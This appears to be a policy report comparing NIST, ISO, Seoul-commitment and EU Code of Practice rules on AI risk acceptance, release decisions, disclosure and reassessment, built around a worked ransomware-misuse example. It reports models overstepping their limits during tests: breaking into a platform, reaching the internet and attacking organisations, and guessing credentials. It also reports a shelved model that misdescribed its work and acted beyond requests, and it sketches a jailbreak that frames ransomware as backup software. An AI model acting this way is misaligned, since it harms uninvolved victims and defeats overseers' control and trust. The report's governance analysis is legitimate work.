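StackAware accepted these risks as a customer and did not release a model. For organisations that do, the guidance in Annex B of ISO/IEC 42001 mentions release criteria and management sign-offs, but the related controls are not mandatory. NIST's crosswalk links that annex's guidance, not clause 6.1.3 on accepting residual risks, to the AI RMF's outcome on whether to proceed. A company could therefore have signed off on its residual risks and still have no clear rule about who approves a launch.

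ISO/IEC 23894 recommends a version of the same step. It follows ISO 31000, which lists retaining a risk "by informed decision" as one way to treat it. This wording excludes accepting a risk by neglect, such as without reading the risk statement. Other options include avoiding the risk by not starting the activity or by stopping it, and taking more risk to pursue an opportunity. The treatment plan should also identify who is accountable for approving it.

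### Whether to proceed under the NIST documents and the Seoul pledge

In the AI RMF, NIST separates the release decision from the response to each risk. Under MANAGE 1.1, an organisation determines whether the system achieves its purposes and whether development or deployment should proceed. A chatbot that harms nobody but answers few questions correctly could fail to achieve its purposes. Under MANAGE 1.3, the organisation plans and documents its responses to high-priority risks. These responses may include mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting a risk.

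MEASURE 2.6 limits which risks an organisation may accept, as does NIST's advice to stop development and deployment when risk is unacceptable. MANAGE 1.3 sets no such limit. NIST says organisations should stop "in a safe manner", which matters when people already depend on a system. For example, a hospital that switched off a diagnostic tool overnight might leave its radiologists with hundreds of unread scans.

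An organisation can also decide to stop earlier, after the MAP stage, in which it works out a system's purpose, setting and possible effects. By then it should know enough to make an initial go/no-go decision about whether to design, develop or deploy the system. Abandoning a project is much easier at that point than after paying for the training.

GOVERN 2.3 makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about the risks of development and deployment. Leaders may delegate a decision to a committee, but they remain accountable for it. The wording of MANAGE 1.1 does not call for a record of the decision, so a company could approve a launch by phone and still meet the outcome. The generative AI profile partly fills this gap by suggesting a deployment approval policy and documented decision processes for risks within tolerance.

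AI 800-1 gives better guidance on documenting the decision. If a developer cannot adequately manage the risk with safeguards, Practice 5.3 recommends deciding whether to modify or delay the deployment. NIST suggests considering more safeguards, more time to produce a reliable estimate, or a more limited release. The developer then documents why it found that it had adequately managed the misuse risk, including that the risk was within its tolerances. The ransomware company's record would have to connect the $3.3 million estimate to the $5 million limit, so "approved by the launch committee" would not be enough.

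The draft does not identify who should make this decision, although Practice 2.2 recommends planning for it. Practice 5.3 mentions modifying or delaying a deployment but not cancelling it, so a developer that never found an adequate safeguard would in effect have to delay for ever.

NIST also suggests deploying models in ways that produce real-world evidence without significant misuse risk. The company in the ransomware example could open its model to 500 vetted customers for two months and watch for abuse before deciding on a public launch. This works only if the company can still withdraw access. NIST notes in an appendix that developers have very little ability to reverse a release once a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) are widely available. Whoever approves publishing the weights therefore also accepts the risk from every future method of misusing them.

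In the Seoul commitments, companies promise that, "in the extreme", they will not develop or deploy a model at all if mitigations cannot keep its risks below their thresholds. Because the promise covers development, a company cannot satisfy it just by keeping a dangerous model in-house. But a company that expects to find a mitigation later could argue that the risks can still be kept below the thresholds, and continue development. The commitments leave each company to assign roles and responsibilities, and do not specify who makes the final decision.

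### The Code's sequence

The Code treats finding a risk acceptable and deciding to proceed as separate steps. Under Measure 4.1 in the European Commission's chapter, a signatory applies its acceptance criteria, with a safety margin, to each systemic risk and to the overall risk. Under Measure 4.2, it may develop, market or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable, but it is not obliged to do so.

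If the risks are unacceptable, or will foreseeably become so soon, the signatory must act before proceeding. It has to do three things:

1. Keep the model off the market, restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary.
2. Add safety or security mitigations.
3. Identify and analyse the risks again and make a new finding.

If the ransomware company added a second filter, it could not launch immediately on the assumption that the filter would help. It would have to repeat the assessment, though the Code allows it to reuse earlier work that is still appropriate.

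Measure 4.2 has no exception for a senior executive who wants to proceed anyway. This makes it stricter than clause 6.1.3 of ISO/IEC 42001, where management's approval is the central step. A signatory could still loosen its criteria and then find the risk acceptable, but it would have to explain the change in its Framework's changelog.

Under Measure 7.2, the signatory must justify in detail in its Model Report why the risks are acceptable, give details of the safety margins, and describe how it decided to proceed. It must also list the conditions that would undermine this justification. These conditions are most useful when someone can observe them. For example, staff would know when to reopen the decision if the condition were "if a repeat of the red-team test succeeds in more than 10% of attempts", but "if the threat landscape changes" is too vague because it could apply at any time.

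The Model Report is due when a model goes on the market, so the Code produces a much fuller record of decisions to release models than of decisions to withhold them. A decision to withhold a model can be just as informative, because it shows where a company's risk limit prevented a release.

### How large a safety margin

The Code's safety margin must be appropriate to the risk and allow for uncertainty and change in the sources of risk, the assessment and the mitigations. For example, the model may become more capable after the assessment, testers may have failed to draw out everything it could do, or people may get round the mitigations or disable them.

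In the ransomware example, suppose that planned improvements to the company's model would raise losses by 20%. Past experience suggests that the true success rate of attacks is 25% higher than the company's red teams find, and the company expects criminals to get 30% more attacks past the safeguards as they learn. Together, these adjustments multiply the estimate by 1.95 (1.2 × 1.25 × 1.3), raising it from $3.3 million to $6.5 million, which is over the $5 million limit.

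With this margin, the model would pass only if the red team succeeded in at most 15 of 200 attempts. Without it, the limit would be 30. The red team succeeded in 20, so the company could proceed without the margin but not with it. Multiplying the three figures assumes that all the problems occur together. If the company thought this unlikely, it could argue for a smaller margin, but it would have to defend that argument in the Model Report.

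AI 800-1 makes the margin optional. Under Practice 5.3, a developer should "consider" leaving one, and consider a larger one for risks that are more severe or less certain. NIST's reasons overlap with the Code's, since it notes that attackers may keep learning how to misuse the model and defeat its safeguards after release. The Code requires details of the margin, but the documentation listed under Practice 5.3 does not specifically include it.

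NIST's definition is also slightly confusing. It describes the margin as a buffer between the risk measured before deployment and the actual risk afterwards, but a developer cannot choose how far the actual risk will differ from its estimate. The developer can allow for the difference by raising the estimate or lowering the limit, and the two methods give the same answer. For example, doubling an estimate of $3.3 million and comparing it with a limit of $5 million is equivalent to comparing $3.3 million with a limit of $2.5 million.

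Neither document specifies how large the margin should be, and the other five do not explicitly call for one. A company that uses capability tiers needs to express its margin in the units of its test. For instance, if a tier begins when 50% of novices can complete an attack, the company might apply that tier's protections once 40% can. A large margin does not help if the limit is too high. If the ransomware company had set its limit at $50 million, it could double its estimate and still be well below the limit.

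### Four responsibilities inside the company

Measure 8.1 of the Code requires signatories to allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk. A signatory that uses the arrangement described in the measure is presumed to have met it, provided the arrangement is appropriate to the risks. Smaller companies may use simpler versions of the arrangement.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it in the model arrangement |
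|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and mitigates risk | A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research |
| Support and monitoring | Supporting and checking risk management, including conducting risk assessments | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run those activities |
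| Assurance | Advising the board or independent body on whether the processes are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help as appropriate |

The head of research or product owns the risk because that person can change what creates it. That person usually also wants to launch the model, so someone else has to monitor the risk. If the ransomware company's head of product also supervised the red team's estimates, an estimate might well come out at $4.9 million instead of $5.1 million.

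None of the four descriptions expressly includes the release decision. If the head of product wants to launch and the chief risk officer objects, the Code does not determine whose view prevails. Measure 7.2 requires the signatory to explain how it made the decision only after making it. A company would do well to settle this beforehand, for example by agreeing to refer such disagreements to the board committee.

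The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, offers help with interpreting these provisions. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification, and provides a detailed checklist for it. It considers the text's ordinary meaning, legal context and purpose, and applies general principles of EU law, including proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a provision should have practical effect. It also relates the Code's requirements to good practice in other safety-critical industries.

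Who has the final say could depend on whether Measure 8.1 is read according to its ordinary meaning or its purpose. On the ordinary meaning, a committee that oversees a process does not necessarily make the decisions. But if the purpose is to make responsibilities clear, a company where nobody knows who can stop a launch would struggle to show that it had complied.

Measure 8.3 also requires signatories to promote a healthy risk culture. Its examples include letting staff challenge decisions about risk and giving assessors enough independence and suitable incentives. This matters because a chief risk officer with a formal right to object may not use it if the last person who did lost their job.

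The table compares the seven documents on the decision itself.

| Document | Accepting a particular risk | Deciding whether to proceed | Who decides | Record of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | Explicit, as one option | Explicit | Executive leadership takes responsibility | Explicit for risk responses only |
| Generative AI profile | Implied for risks within tolerance | Explicit, through an approval policy | Not specified | Explicit for risks within tolerance |
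| AI 800-1, second draft | Implied by the finding that risk is within tolerance | Explicit | Not specified | Explicit, with the basis for the finding |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Explicit | Only in guidance on controls | Designated management, for residual risks | Implied by records of risk treatment |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Explicit | Implied by the option of avoiding the activity | Whoever the plan makes accountable | Explicit |
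| Seoul commitments | Implied by the thresholds | Explicit, including a promise to refuse | The company, which assigns the roles | No specific demand |
| The Code | Explicit | Explicit, for development and use as well as release | The signatory, which must explain how it decided | Explicit for models it places on the market |

### OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows how much of a decision about accepting risk can remain private. The company confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release the model, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model was meant to follow GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, and to handle harder tasks with less human help.

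Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model OpenAI shelved was less lazy but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised task and on how it described its work to the user. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations of these behaviours. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the model would also go beyond a request without checking back for further directions.

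These accounts give the company's reasons but do not identify the person or committee that made the decision. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decisions. If OpenAI followed this procedure for GPT-6.1 Astra, its leadership made the decision, but Jain's published explanation does not confirm that.

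The framework may not have supplied the criterion either. Its thresholds concern dangerous capabilities, and reaching one does not necessarily prevent a release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to meet the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The model therefore needed stronger safeguards, and OpenAI released it two days later. The problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was its behavior, which a capability threshold does not measure.

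OpenAI's second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, deals with its legal duties, and the company says the two documents together describe its practices. Jain's statement does not connect "the bar" to either document, and it gives no score, limit or safety margin. The bar might have been a fixed pass mark or a rule that each model must behave at least as well as the last. The second kind of rule would be weak if the last model had behaved badly. Outsiders also cannot tell whether OpenAI set the bar before it saw the results.

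The refusal is still good evidence that test results can stop a launch shortly before it is due, even at a company with strong commercial reasons to proceed. In the AI RMF's terms, OpenAI made a MANAGE 1.1 determination not to launch. But if OpenAI had decided to launch, the same public record would not have satisfied Practice 5.3 of AI 800-1, because it does not give a basis for the decision that anyone could check.

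OpenAI wants similar decisions to come earlier. On the day it confirmed the cancellation, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration for now. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI had also suspended training that lets its most capable models use tools, after incidents involving its test models.

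### Accepting risks that other people bear

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be responsible for deciding whether to release its own potentially dangerous product. The objection applies to risk acceptance in general. StackAware would have borne much of the possible damage when it accepted that its own data might leak, whereas most of the $3.3 million in expected losses that the ransomware company accepts would fall on people who have never heard of the company.

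This affects which mitigations look worthwhile. The company's safeguards reduce expected losses by $16.7 million a year. If the company bears 5% of those losses, through lawsuits and lost business, the safeguards save it only about $830,000. If the safeguards cost $2 million a year to run, a company that counted only its own losses would switch them off.

Developers can reply that businesses routinely impose risks on strangers. Car makers sell vehicles that will kill some pedestrians, without asking each pedestrian for permission. Strangers also benefit, since a model that writes software can help a hospital fix the flaws that ransomware exploits. The developer usually knows the model best, and the Astra decision shows that a developer can refuse to accept a risk.

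These are good reasons for the developer to assess the risk and to be able to refuse a release, but weaker reasons for it alone to approve one. Car makers must meet safety rules they did not write, and regulators can order recalls. A developer's knowledge is valuable to an outside decision-maker, but the developer still has a financial interest in the decision. One company's refusal also does not bind its competitors. Management's signature under ISO/IEC 42001 is useful because it makes someone accountable, but it cannot replace the consent of the people at risk.

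All seven documents leave the decision with the organisation, though most give outsiders some chance to influence it. Organisations that follow the AI RMF collect and consider feedback from people outside the development team (GOVERN 5.1), in addition to any consultation their risk tolerance calls for. Under MEASURE 3.3, users and affected communities can report problems and appeal against a system's outcomes. An appeal could help someone whom a system wrongly refused a loan, but it gives them no say in whether the lender uses the system. The generative AI profile suggests asking affected communities which uses are unacceptable.

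NIST's AI 800-1 recommends formal processes for reaching a timely conclusion on each concern raised by the public, employees or contractors. But this recommendation appears in the guidance on monitoring misuse, and the developer itself decides on the concerns. NIST also recommends publishing relevant details of how the developer makes its deployment decisions.

The two ISO standards have organisations consider the consequences for people outside the organisation, and ISO/IEC 23894 advises consulting them, but neither standard gives them any power over the decision to accept a risk. In the Seoul commitments, companies promise to explain how, "if at all", governments, civil society, academics and the public are involved in assessing the risks and their safety frameworks, so a company that involves none of them can keep the promise by saying so.

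The Code addresses the decision more directly. Signatories must describe in their Framework whether input from external actors, including governments, influences their decisions to proceed and, if so, through what process. In the Model Report, they must then describe whether such input informed the decision about that model, and whether and how input from independent evaluators informed it. As under the Seoul commitments, a signatory may report that external input played no part. The Code mentions surveys and community consultations only as examples of ways to gather information about a risk.

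The strongest outside power comes from the AI Act, the legislation behind the Code. Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and a provider that does not comply can be fined. But providers don't need the Commission's approval before a launch, so the Commission will usually use this power after the company has already accepted the risk on everyone else's behalf. A recall would also not retrieve copies of a model's weights that people have already downloaded.

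## Who sees the record and when it must be redone

Before the ransomware company releases its model, it should have a limit, a red-team report, an estimate of the remaining risk and a decision to accept it. Most of the people an attack might harm will never see any of this record. The documents the company follows determine how much of it auditors, regulators and the public see. The record also goes out of date, because the red team could try only the attacks it knew about at the time.

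### Audits, certificates and transparency reports

ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require an organisation to publish its risk records and lets it decide how long to keep them. A certification auditor reads a sample of these records in confidence and reports to the organisation. In the ransomware example, the auditor could read about the 20 successful attacks, while a customer would normally see only the certificate.

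A certificate identifies the organisation, the standard, the activities it covers and the dates between which it is valid. The activities are the most important part to check, because if they are "customer support tools", the auditor may never have looked at how the company assesses the model that writes software. A customer can also ask for the statement of applicability, in which the organisation lists the controls it uses and justifies leaving out others. That statement would not include the red team's 10% success rate, so the customer would also need the test report, and might have to make receiving it a condition of buying.

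Certificates usually last three years, with an audit at least once a year, and a company can release several models between audits. Annex A of the standard includes controls on informing users, letting outsiders report harm and telling users about incidents, but a company could apply all of these controls without publishing an estimate of residual risk.

AI 800-1 goes further, recommending in Practice 7.1 that developers regularly publish transparency reports for the public, for example with each major version of a model. These reports would cover the methods and results of tests before and after deployment, the safeguards on each distribution channel, and what businesses that build on the model should do to manage misuse. NIST advises developers to describe their test data and methods as fully as they can without endangering public safety, and their safeguards as fully as they can without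 making those safeguards ineffective. Both limits apply to the level of detail, so neither is a good reason to leave out a test result altogether.

Practice 7.2 recommends sharing more with other developers and businesses in the supply chain, as appropriate. They would get at least the information in the draft's documentation lists, including the assessed misuse risk of each deployment. However, NIST marks one item in those lists "for internal use", a summary of possible limitations in the developer's tests and safeguards, possible deficiencies in its risk management, and any errors it has found in its own disclosures. Practice 7.1 doesn't specifically recommend publishing corrections of such errors, although the next transparency report would be an obvious place for them.

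In the Seoul commitments, companies promise to be publicly transparent about how they carry out their other promises. They may withhold details that would increase risk, or that would give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the good that publication would do society. Even then, trusted actors such as their home governments should get a fuller account, as appropriate. Commercial sensitivity alone therefore doesn't justify secrecy, because a company has to weigh it against the benefit to society. But each company makes that judgment itself, and it doesn't promise to say what it left out.

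### The Model Report and its public summary

Under Measure 7.7 of the Code, a signatory must give the AI Office access to its Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. It may redact the report only where national security law requires. It must provide any updates within five business days of confirming them.

If the AI Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may deliver the report or an update up to 15 business days late, but it must send an interim report without delay. The interim report contains the reasons for accepting the risk, the safety margins, and any developments that materially change the wider risk, such as a new training technique. It need not contain the test results, the risk estimates, the description of the mitigations or the outside evaluators' reports. So for about three weeks after a launch, the AI Office may have the company's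 conclusion but little of the evidence for it.

This delay matters little for a model that people use through the company's own service. The ransomware model's expected losses are $3.3 million a year, or about $190,000 over three weeks, and the company can still withdraw access if the full report reveals a problem. But if the company has published the weights, people may have made thousands of copies before the AI Office reads the first test result.

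Measure 10.1 covers the files behind the report. A signatory must keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, its evaluations and its safety mitigations for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and provide them if the AI Office asks. It must also keep track of the key decisions in its risk management, though the Code does not clearly extend the ten-year period to these. A company would be wise to keep both for ten years, since a test report is much less useful to an investigator who cannot find out what managers decided after they read it.

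The public sees much less, because Measure 10.2 requires a signatory to publish summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. A published Model Report summary describes the assessment results and mitigations at a high level, leaving out anything that would undermine the mitigations or reveal sensitive commercial information. The signatory does not have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model.

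The AI Office's access to the full report is a weak reason for a signatory to conclude that publication is never necessary. Businesses that build on the model need to know which risks its safeguards leave for them to handle, and outside researchers cannot check a claim they have not seen. The European Commission's text also recognises elsewhere that assessing and mitigating these risks takes cooperation with such businesses, academics and civil society.

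The public may also hear from independent evaluators. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safety mitigations, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. A signatory may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and may not normally delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. A weakness missing from a company's summary could still become public within about six weeks of an evaluator reporting it.

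| Document | Who can see the full record | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation, and an auditor who samples it | The certificate, if there is one |
| The Code | The AI Office, which can also request the supporting files | A summary, where necessary |
| Seoul commitments | The company, which should share more with trusted actors as appropriate | An account of how the company keeps its promises, with exceptions |
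| ISO/IEC 23894 | The organisation and the stakeholders it chooses to inform | No specific demand |
| AI 800-1, second draft | The developer, with much of it open to others in the supply chain as appropriate | Regular transparency reports |
| AI RMF | The organisation | Residual risks for buyers and users, and incidents for affected communities |
| Generative AI profile | The organisation | Suggested transparency reports for stakeholders |

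### European enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It may evaluate a model itself, restrict access to it, and fine the provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The maximum is the higher of the two figures.

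Fines of this size could change which safeguards a company finds worth paying for. The ransomware company's safeguards cost $2 million a year and prevent only about $830,000 of its own losses. If switching them off brought a 10% chance each year of a €15 million fine, keeping them would be cheaper.

A fine deters only if someone is likely to discover the breach. The EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The chairs who led the Code's drafting had urged the Commission to enlarge the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff.

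The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents general-purpose AI providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on their duties under Article 55, which include evaluating models and mitigating risks. The AI Office also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for businesses that build on other companies' models.

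Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing the models, how much access outside evaluators get, how they use outside safety advice, and how they monitor models after release. Some providers didn't receive a request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. If a provider doesn't answer, the Commission can send another request and then fine it for failing to respond.

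On this account, the requests were mostly about procedures, though they came close to covering evidence that mitigations work. A developer could explain how it protects its weights and how many evaluators it admits without revealing how often attackers get past its ransomware filter. The questions on Article 55 may have covered this evidence, since a full answer about mitigating risks should include whether the mitigations work. Signatories of the Code should in any case have put their test results in their Model Reports.

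Incidents during testing then took up much of the AI Office's attention. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during a test and attacked three organisations. On 18 September, Google said a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, partly by guessing credentials that it treated as within the test's scope (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

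Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that providers should get their advanced models under control, and that the Commission could go as far as a recall in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). One topic was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

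In November the Commission followed up by asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response, as Uuk notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, the trend Taylor and colleagues had measured. By asking about changed practices, the Commission came closer than in any other publicly described question to asking whether the companies had redone their earlier judgements.

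The Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies on 6 December and had taken no formal step beyond requests for information. It may open formal proceedings in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The AI Act exempts research, which some lawyers argue puts testing before release out of the Commission's reach. But people familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

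The Code's commitments apply throughout a model's life, including development. But a voluntary code cannot extend the law behind it, so if the lawyers are right, a signatory that broke its promises about testing might face no fine. The victims of these incidents had no connection with the tests, so legislators would have good reason to close the gap if a court found one.

A second difficulty is checking what companies report. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers point out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims such as evaluation results. The AI Office could start by repeating a few safeguard tests from a Model Report and comparing the success rates. Even a small team could do this for one or two models a year, and no provider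 would know in advance which tests the office would repeat.

### When an old judgement lapses

A decision to accept a risk depends on the model, its safeguards, how people use it and what attackers know. Any of these can change after the record is signed.

Measure 7.6 of the Code requires an update to the Model Report when the signatory has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its reasons for accepting the risk. The examples include:

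- one of the conditions that the signatory listed in advance has occurred
- the model has changed, for example through more training, new tools or more computing power when it runs
- people are using it differently or building it into different systems
- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one
- better testing methods have appeared, or the old tests no longer represent real use

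Similar models count, so a company cannot ignore an attack merely because it involved a competitor's model. If the company in the ransomware example learns that criminals used a rival's model with much the same safeguards, it has reason to reassess its own.

If the signatory plans to change the model, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before the change reaches the market. After an outside event, it should update the report within a reasonable time, but the Code doesn't specify a number of days.

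Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if a more capable model is less than a month away, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if its capabilities, propensities and affordances (what its setting allows it to do, such as using tools) have not changed. The last exception is a weakness, because methods of defeating a model's safeguards can spread online while the model stays the same. A signatory would still have to update the report once it had grounds to doubt the reasons given in it, but it would no longer have to check every six months. It would be better to repeat a short attack test every six months even when the model is unchanged.

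Under the Code, signatories also run lighter evaluations at trigger points they define in advance, such as after a certain amount of further training. They review the whole Framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if, for example, mitigations have become materially less effective. This review covers any times the signatory failed to follow its own Framework.

Clause 8.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires new risk assessments at planned intervals and when significant changes are proposed or occur. The organisation chooses the intervals, so one company may plan them every quarter and another every two years. Clause 8.3 is stricter about treatments that fail. The organisation must revalidate them by repeating the process in clause 6.1.3, including management's approval, so the manager who accepted the risk based on the old test result must decide again based on the new one.

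The AI RMF calls for organisations to carry out plans for monitoring a system after deployment (MANAGE 4.1). The plans cover feedback from users and others, appeals, incident response, recovery, changes to the system and its retirement. The plans need not include a new decision on whether the risk is acceptable, though MEASURE 2.6 implies one by calling for regular evaluation of safety risks. The generative AI profile adds that organisations should evaluate whether their monitoring is effective, particularly for cyber risks, weapons risks and false statements that a model presents as fact.

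Objective 6 of AI 800-1 gives more practical advice on noticing misuse. NIST recommends monitoring each distribution channel while protecting users' privacy. Inexpensive automated scans can flag suspicious activity for people to examine. NIST also recommends testing the detection system periodically, including by red-teaming, because a month without alerts may mean either that nobody misused the model or that the scanner missed the misuse. To hear about problems the scanner misses, developers should offer rewards for finding flaws and promise not to sue or ban researchers who report them in good faith.

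NIST's draft recommends updating risk assessments and reconsidering safeguards as monitoring produces real-world information. But it sets no interval for doing so, and no level of misuse at which the original release decision lapses.

### A jailbreak four months after release

Suppose the company in the ransomware example improves its filter before launch, and its red team now succeeds in 12 of 200 attempts. The expected loss is $2 million a year, or $3.9 million with the safety margin used earlier. Both figures are under the $5 million limit, so the company releases the model.

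Four months later, someone on a criminal forum explains how to get the model to write ransomware by calling it backup software. The red team tries the method and succeeds in 90 of 200 attempts. The expected loss rises to $15 million a year, three times the limit. The filter is still running as it did at launch, so checking that it was switched on would not reveal the problem.

| Document | What the company would do next | Deadline |
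|---|---|---|
| The Code | Restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add mitigations, repeat the assessment and update the Model Report | A reasonable time for the update, then five business days to send it |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Review and revalidate the treatment, update the plan and get management's approval again | None stated |
| Seoul commitments | Follow its published process for a model that crosses a threshold, and deploy further only if residual risk would stay below it | None stated |
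| ISO/IEC 23894 | Treat the risk again and decide whether what remains is acceptable | None stated |
| AI 800-1, second draft | Carry out its incident response plan, strengthen the safeguards and reassess the risk | None stated |
| AI RMF | Carry out its incident response plan and bring the risk back within tolerance, or take the system out of use | None stated |
| Generative AI profile | As in the AI RMF, and check why monitoring missed the problem, if it did | None stated |

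Deadlines matter because the new method adds $13 million a year to the expected loss, or $250,000 a week. If the company didn't notice the method until its six-month update, two months after the forum post, the delay would add about $2.2 million. The company could stop most of the added loss within hours by limiting the model to vetted customers while engineers worked on the filter. NIST lists similar emergency measures in an appendix to AI 800-1, such as returning to an earlier version or discontinuing the model.

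If criminals use the method in a real attack, the Code also requires an incident report. The first report is due within five days of the company learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, or within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Until the incident is resolved, the company sends an update at least every four weeks. In the final report, due within 60 days of the resolution, the company analyses the root cause, including any safeguards that failed or that attackers got around. Without a real attack, the jailbreak would probably be a near miss, which is a reason to update the Model Report but does not start these deadlines.

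Before restoring full access, the company should test the repaired filter against both the old attacks and the new one, because training it to recognise fake backup software could make it worse at spotting something else. If the team tried only the method from the forum and failed 50 times, the company would know that it had fixed one weakness but would not have a new estimate of the total risk. A new test using all known methods might give 14 successful attacks in 200 attempts. The expected loss would then be about $2.3 million a year, or $4.6 million with the margin, so the company could accept the risk again.

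None of this would work if the company had published the model's weights, because criminals could keep using their own copies without the filter. NIST recommends planning for such cases, but once the weights are public, the company can do little more than warn likely victims and use what it has learned in decisions about later models.

### Publishing weaknesses or withholding them

At launch, the company knew that 12 attacks had worked. If it had published them, a hospital's security staff might have prepared for that kind of ransomware, and businesses using the model could have added their own filters. Researchers could have checked the count, and competitors could have looked for the same weakness in their models. Publication also informs the people who bear the risk that someone else has accepted it for them.

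One argument for withholding findings is that criminals read these reports too. They can reuse an exact prompt that defeats a filter, and a developer may need weeks to retrain the model. NIST asks developers to consider how quickly they could fix a flaw and whether the public would learn of it first. Even success rates published without the prompts could help criminals choose the weakest of several models. A company that must publish embarrassing results also has a reason to hire a less capable red team.

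The company can avoid much of this conflict by publishing the size of the weakness and withholding the method. It could report that five specialists working for two weeks succeeded in 12 of 200 attempts, and that the expected loss is $2 million a year. Criminals would gain little from this because they already assume that some attacks work, and UK AISI's published results confirm it. The figures would be far more useful to a customer comparing two models or a researcher who doubted the estimate of losses. Stating the testers' skill and time also helps with the worry about weak red teams, because it makes a weak test easier to recognise.

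Some information reveals more than a test score but less than instructions for an attack. For example, saying that a filter works less well in some languages would help a business decide where to offer the model, but would also show attackers where to start. It is usually best to tell affected businesses privately, fix the problem and then publish it. A time limit is necessary because the developer could otherwise delay publication indefinitely by leaving the problem unfixed. The Code's limit of 30 business days for evaluators' findings is a reasonable model, and it allows longer in exceptional cases, such as when disclosure would materially increase the systemic risk. Secrecy has little benefit once a method is circulating on a criminal forum.

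The AI Office can check omissions by comparing a signatory's public summary with the unredacted report and asking why a figure is missing. Under AI 800-1 and the Seoul commitments, the developer judges for itself whether disclosure would be dangerous, even though results that could help criminals may also hurt its sales. A developer that relies on those documents could show the full record to an independent evaluator and let the evaluator say publicly whether the omissions were justified.

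## How company frameworks and model reports compare with the requirements

Developers publish two main kinds of document that outsiders can compare with the requirements. A framework sets out in advance how a company will assess and limit risk, while a model report or system card describes what the company found when it assessed a particular model. The most detailed comparisons so far cover frameworks and date from late 2025, so newer policies have made some of their results out of date.

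### Eight developers' policies beside the Code

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, compared the policies of eight developers with the Code's provisions on decisions, oversight, audit, risk culture and reporting. The comparison described the policies but did not score them. FLI found no public safety framework for three of the eight: DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

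The other five differed considerably on who decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made release decisions, which then went to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. At Meta, a leadership team decided after seeing an assessment of residual risk, but FLI could not tell who was on the team. xAI did not define how it reached deployment decisions, and argued that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks a benchmark identified. It is reasonable for a company to weigh benefits against risks, but unless it says how much benefit would justify how much risk, no test result would require it to stop a release.

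Anthropic and OpenAI planned audits, but these would mainly cover security and reveal little about whether a ransomware filter works. FLI found no mention of internal or external audits in Meta's or xAI's framework.

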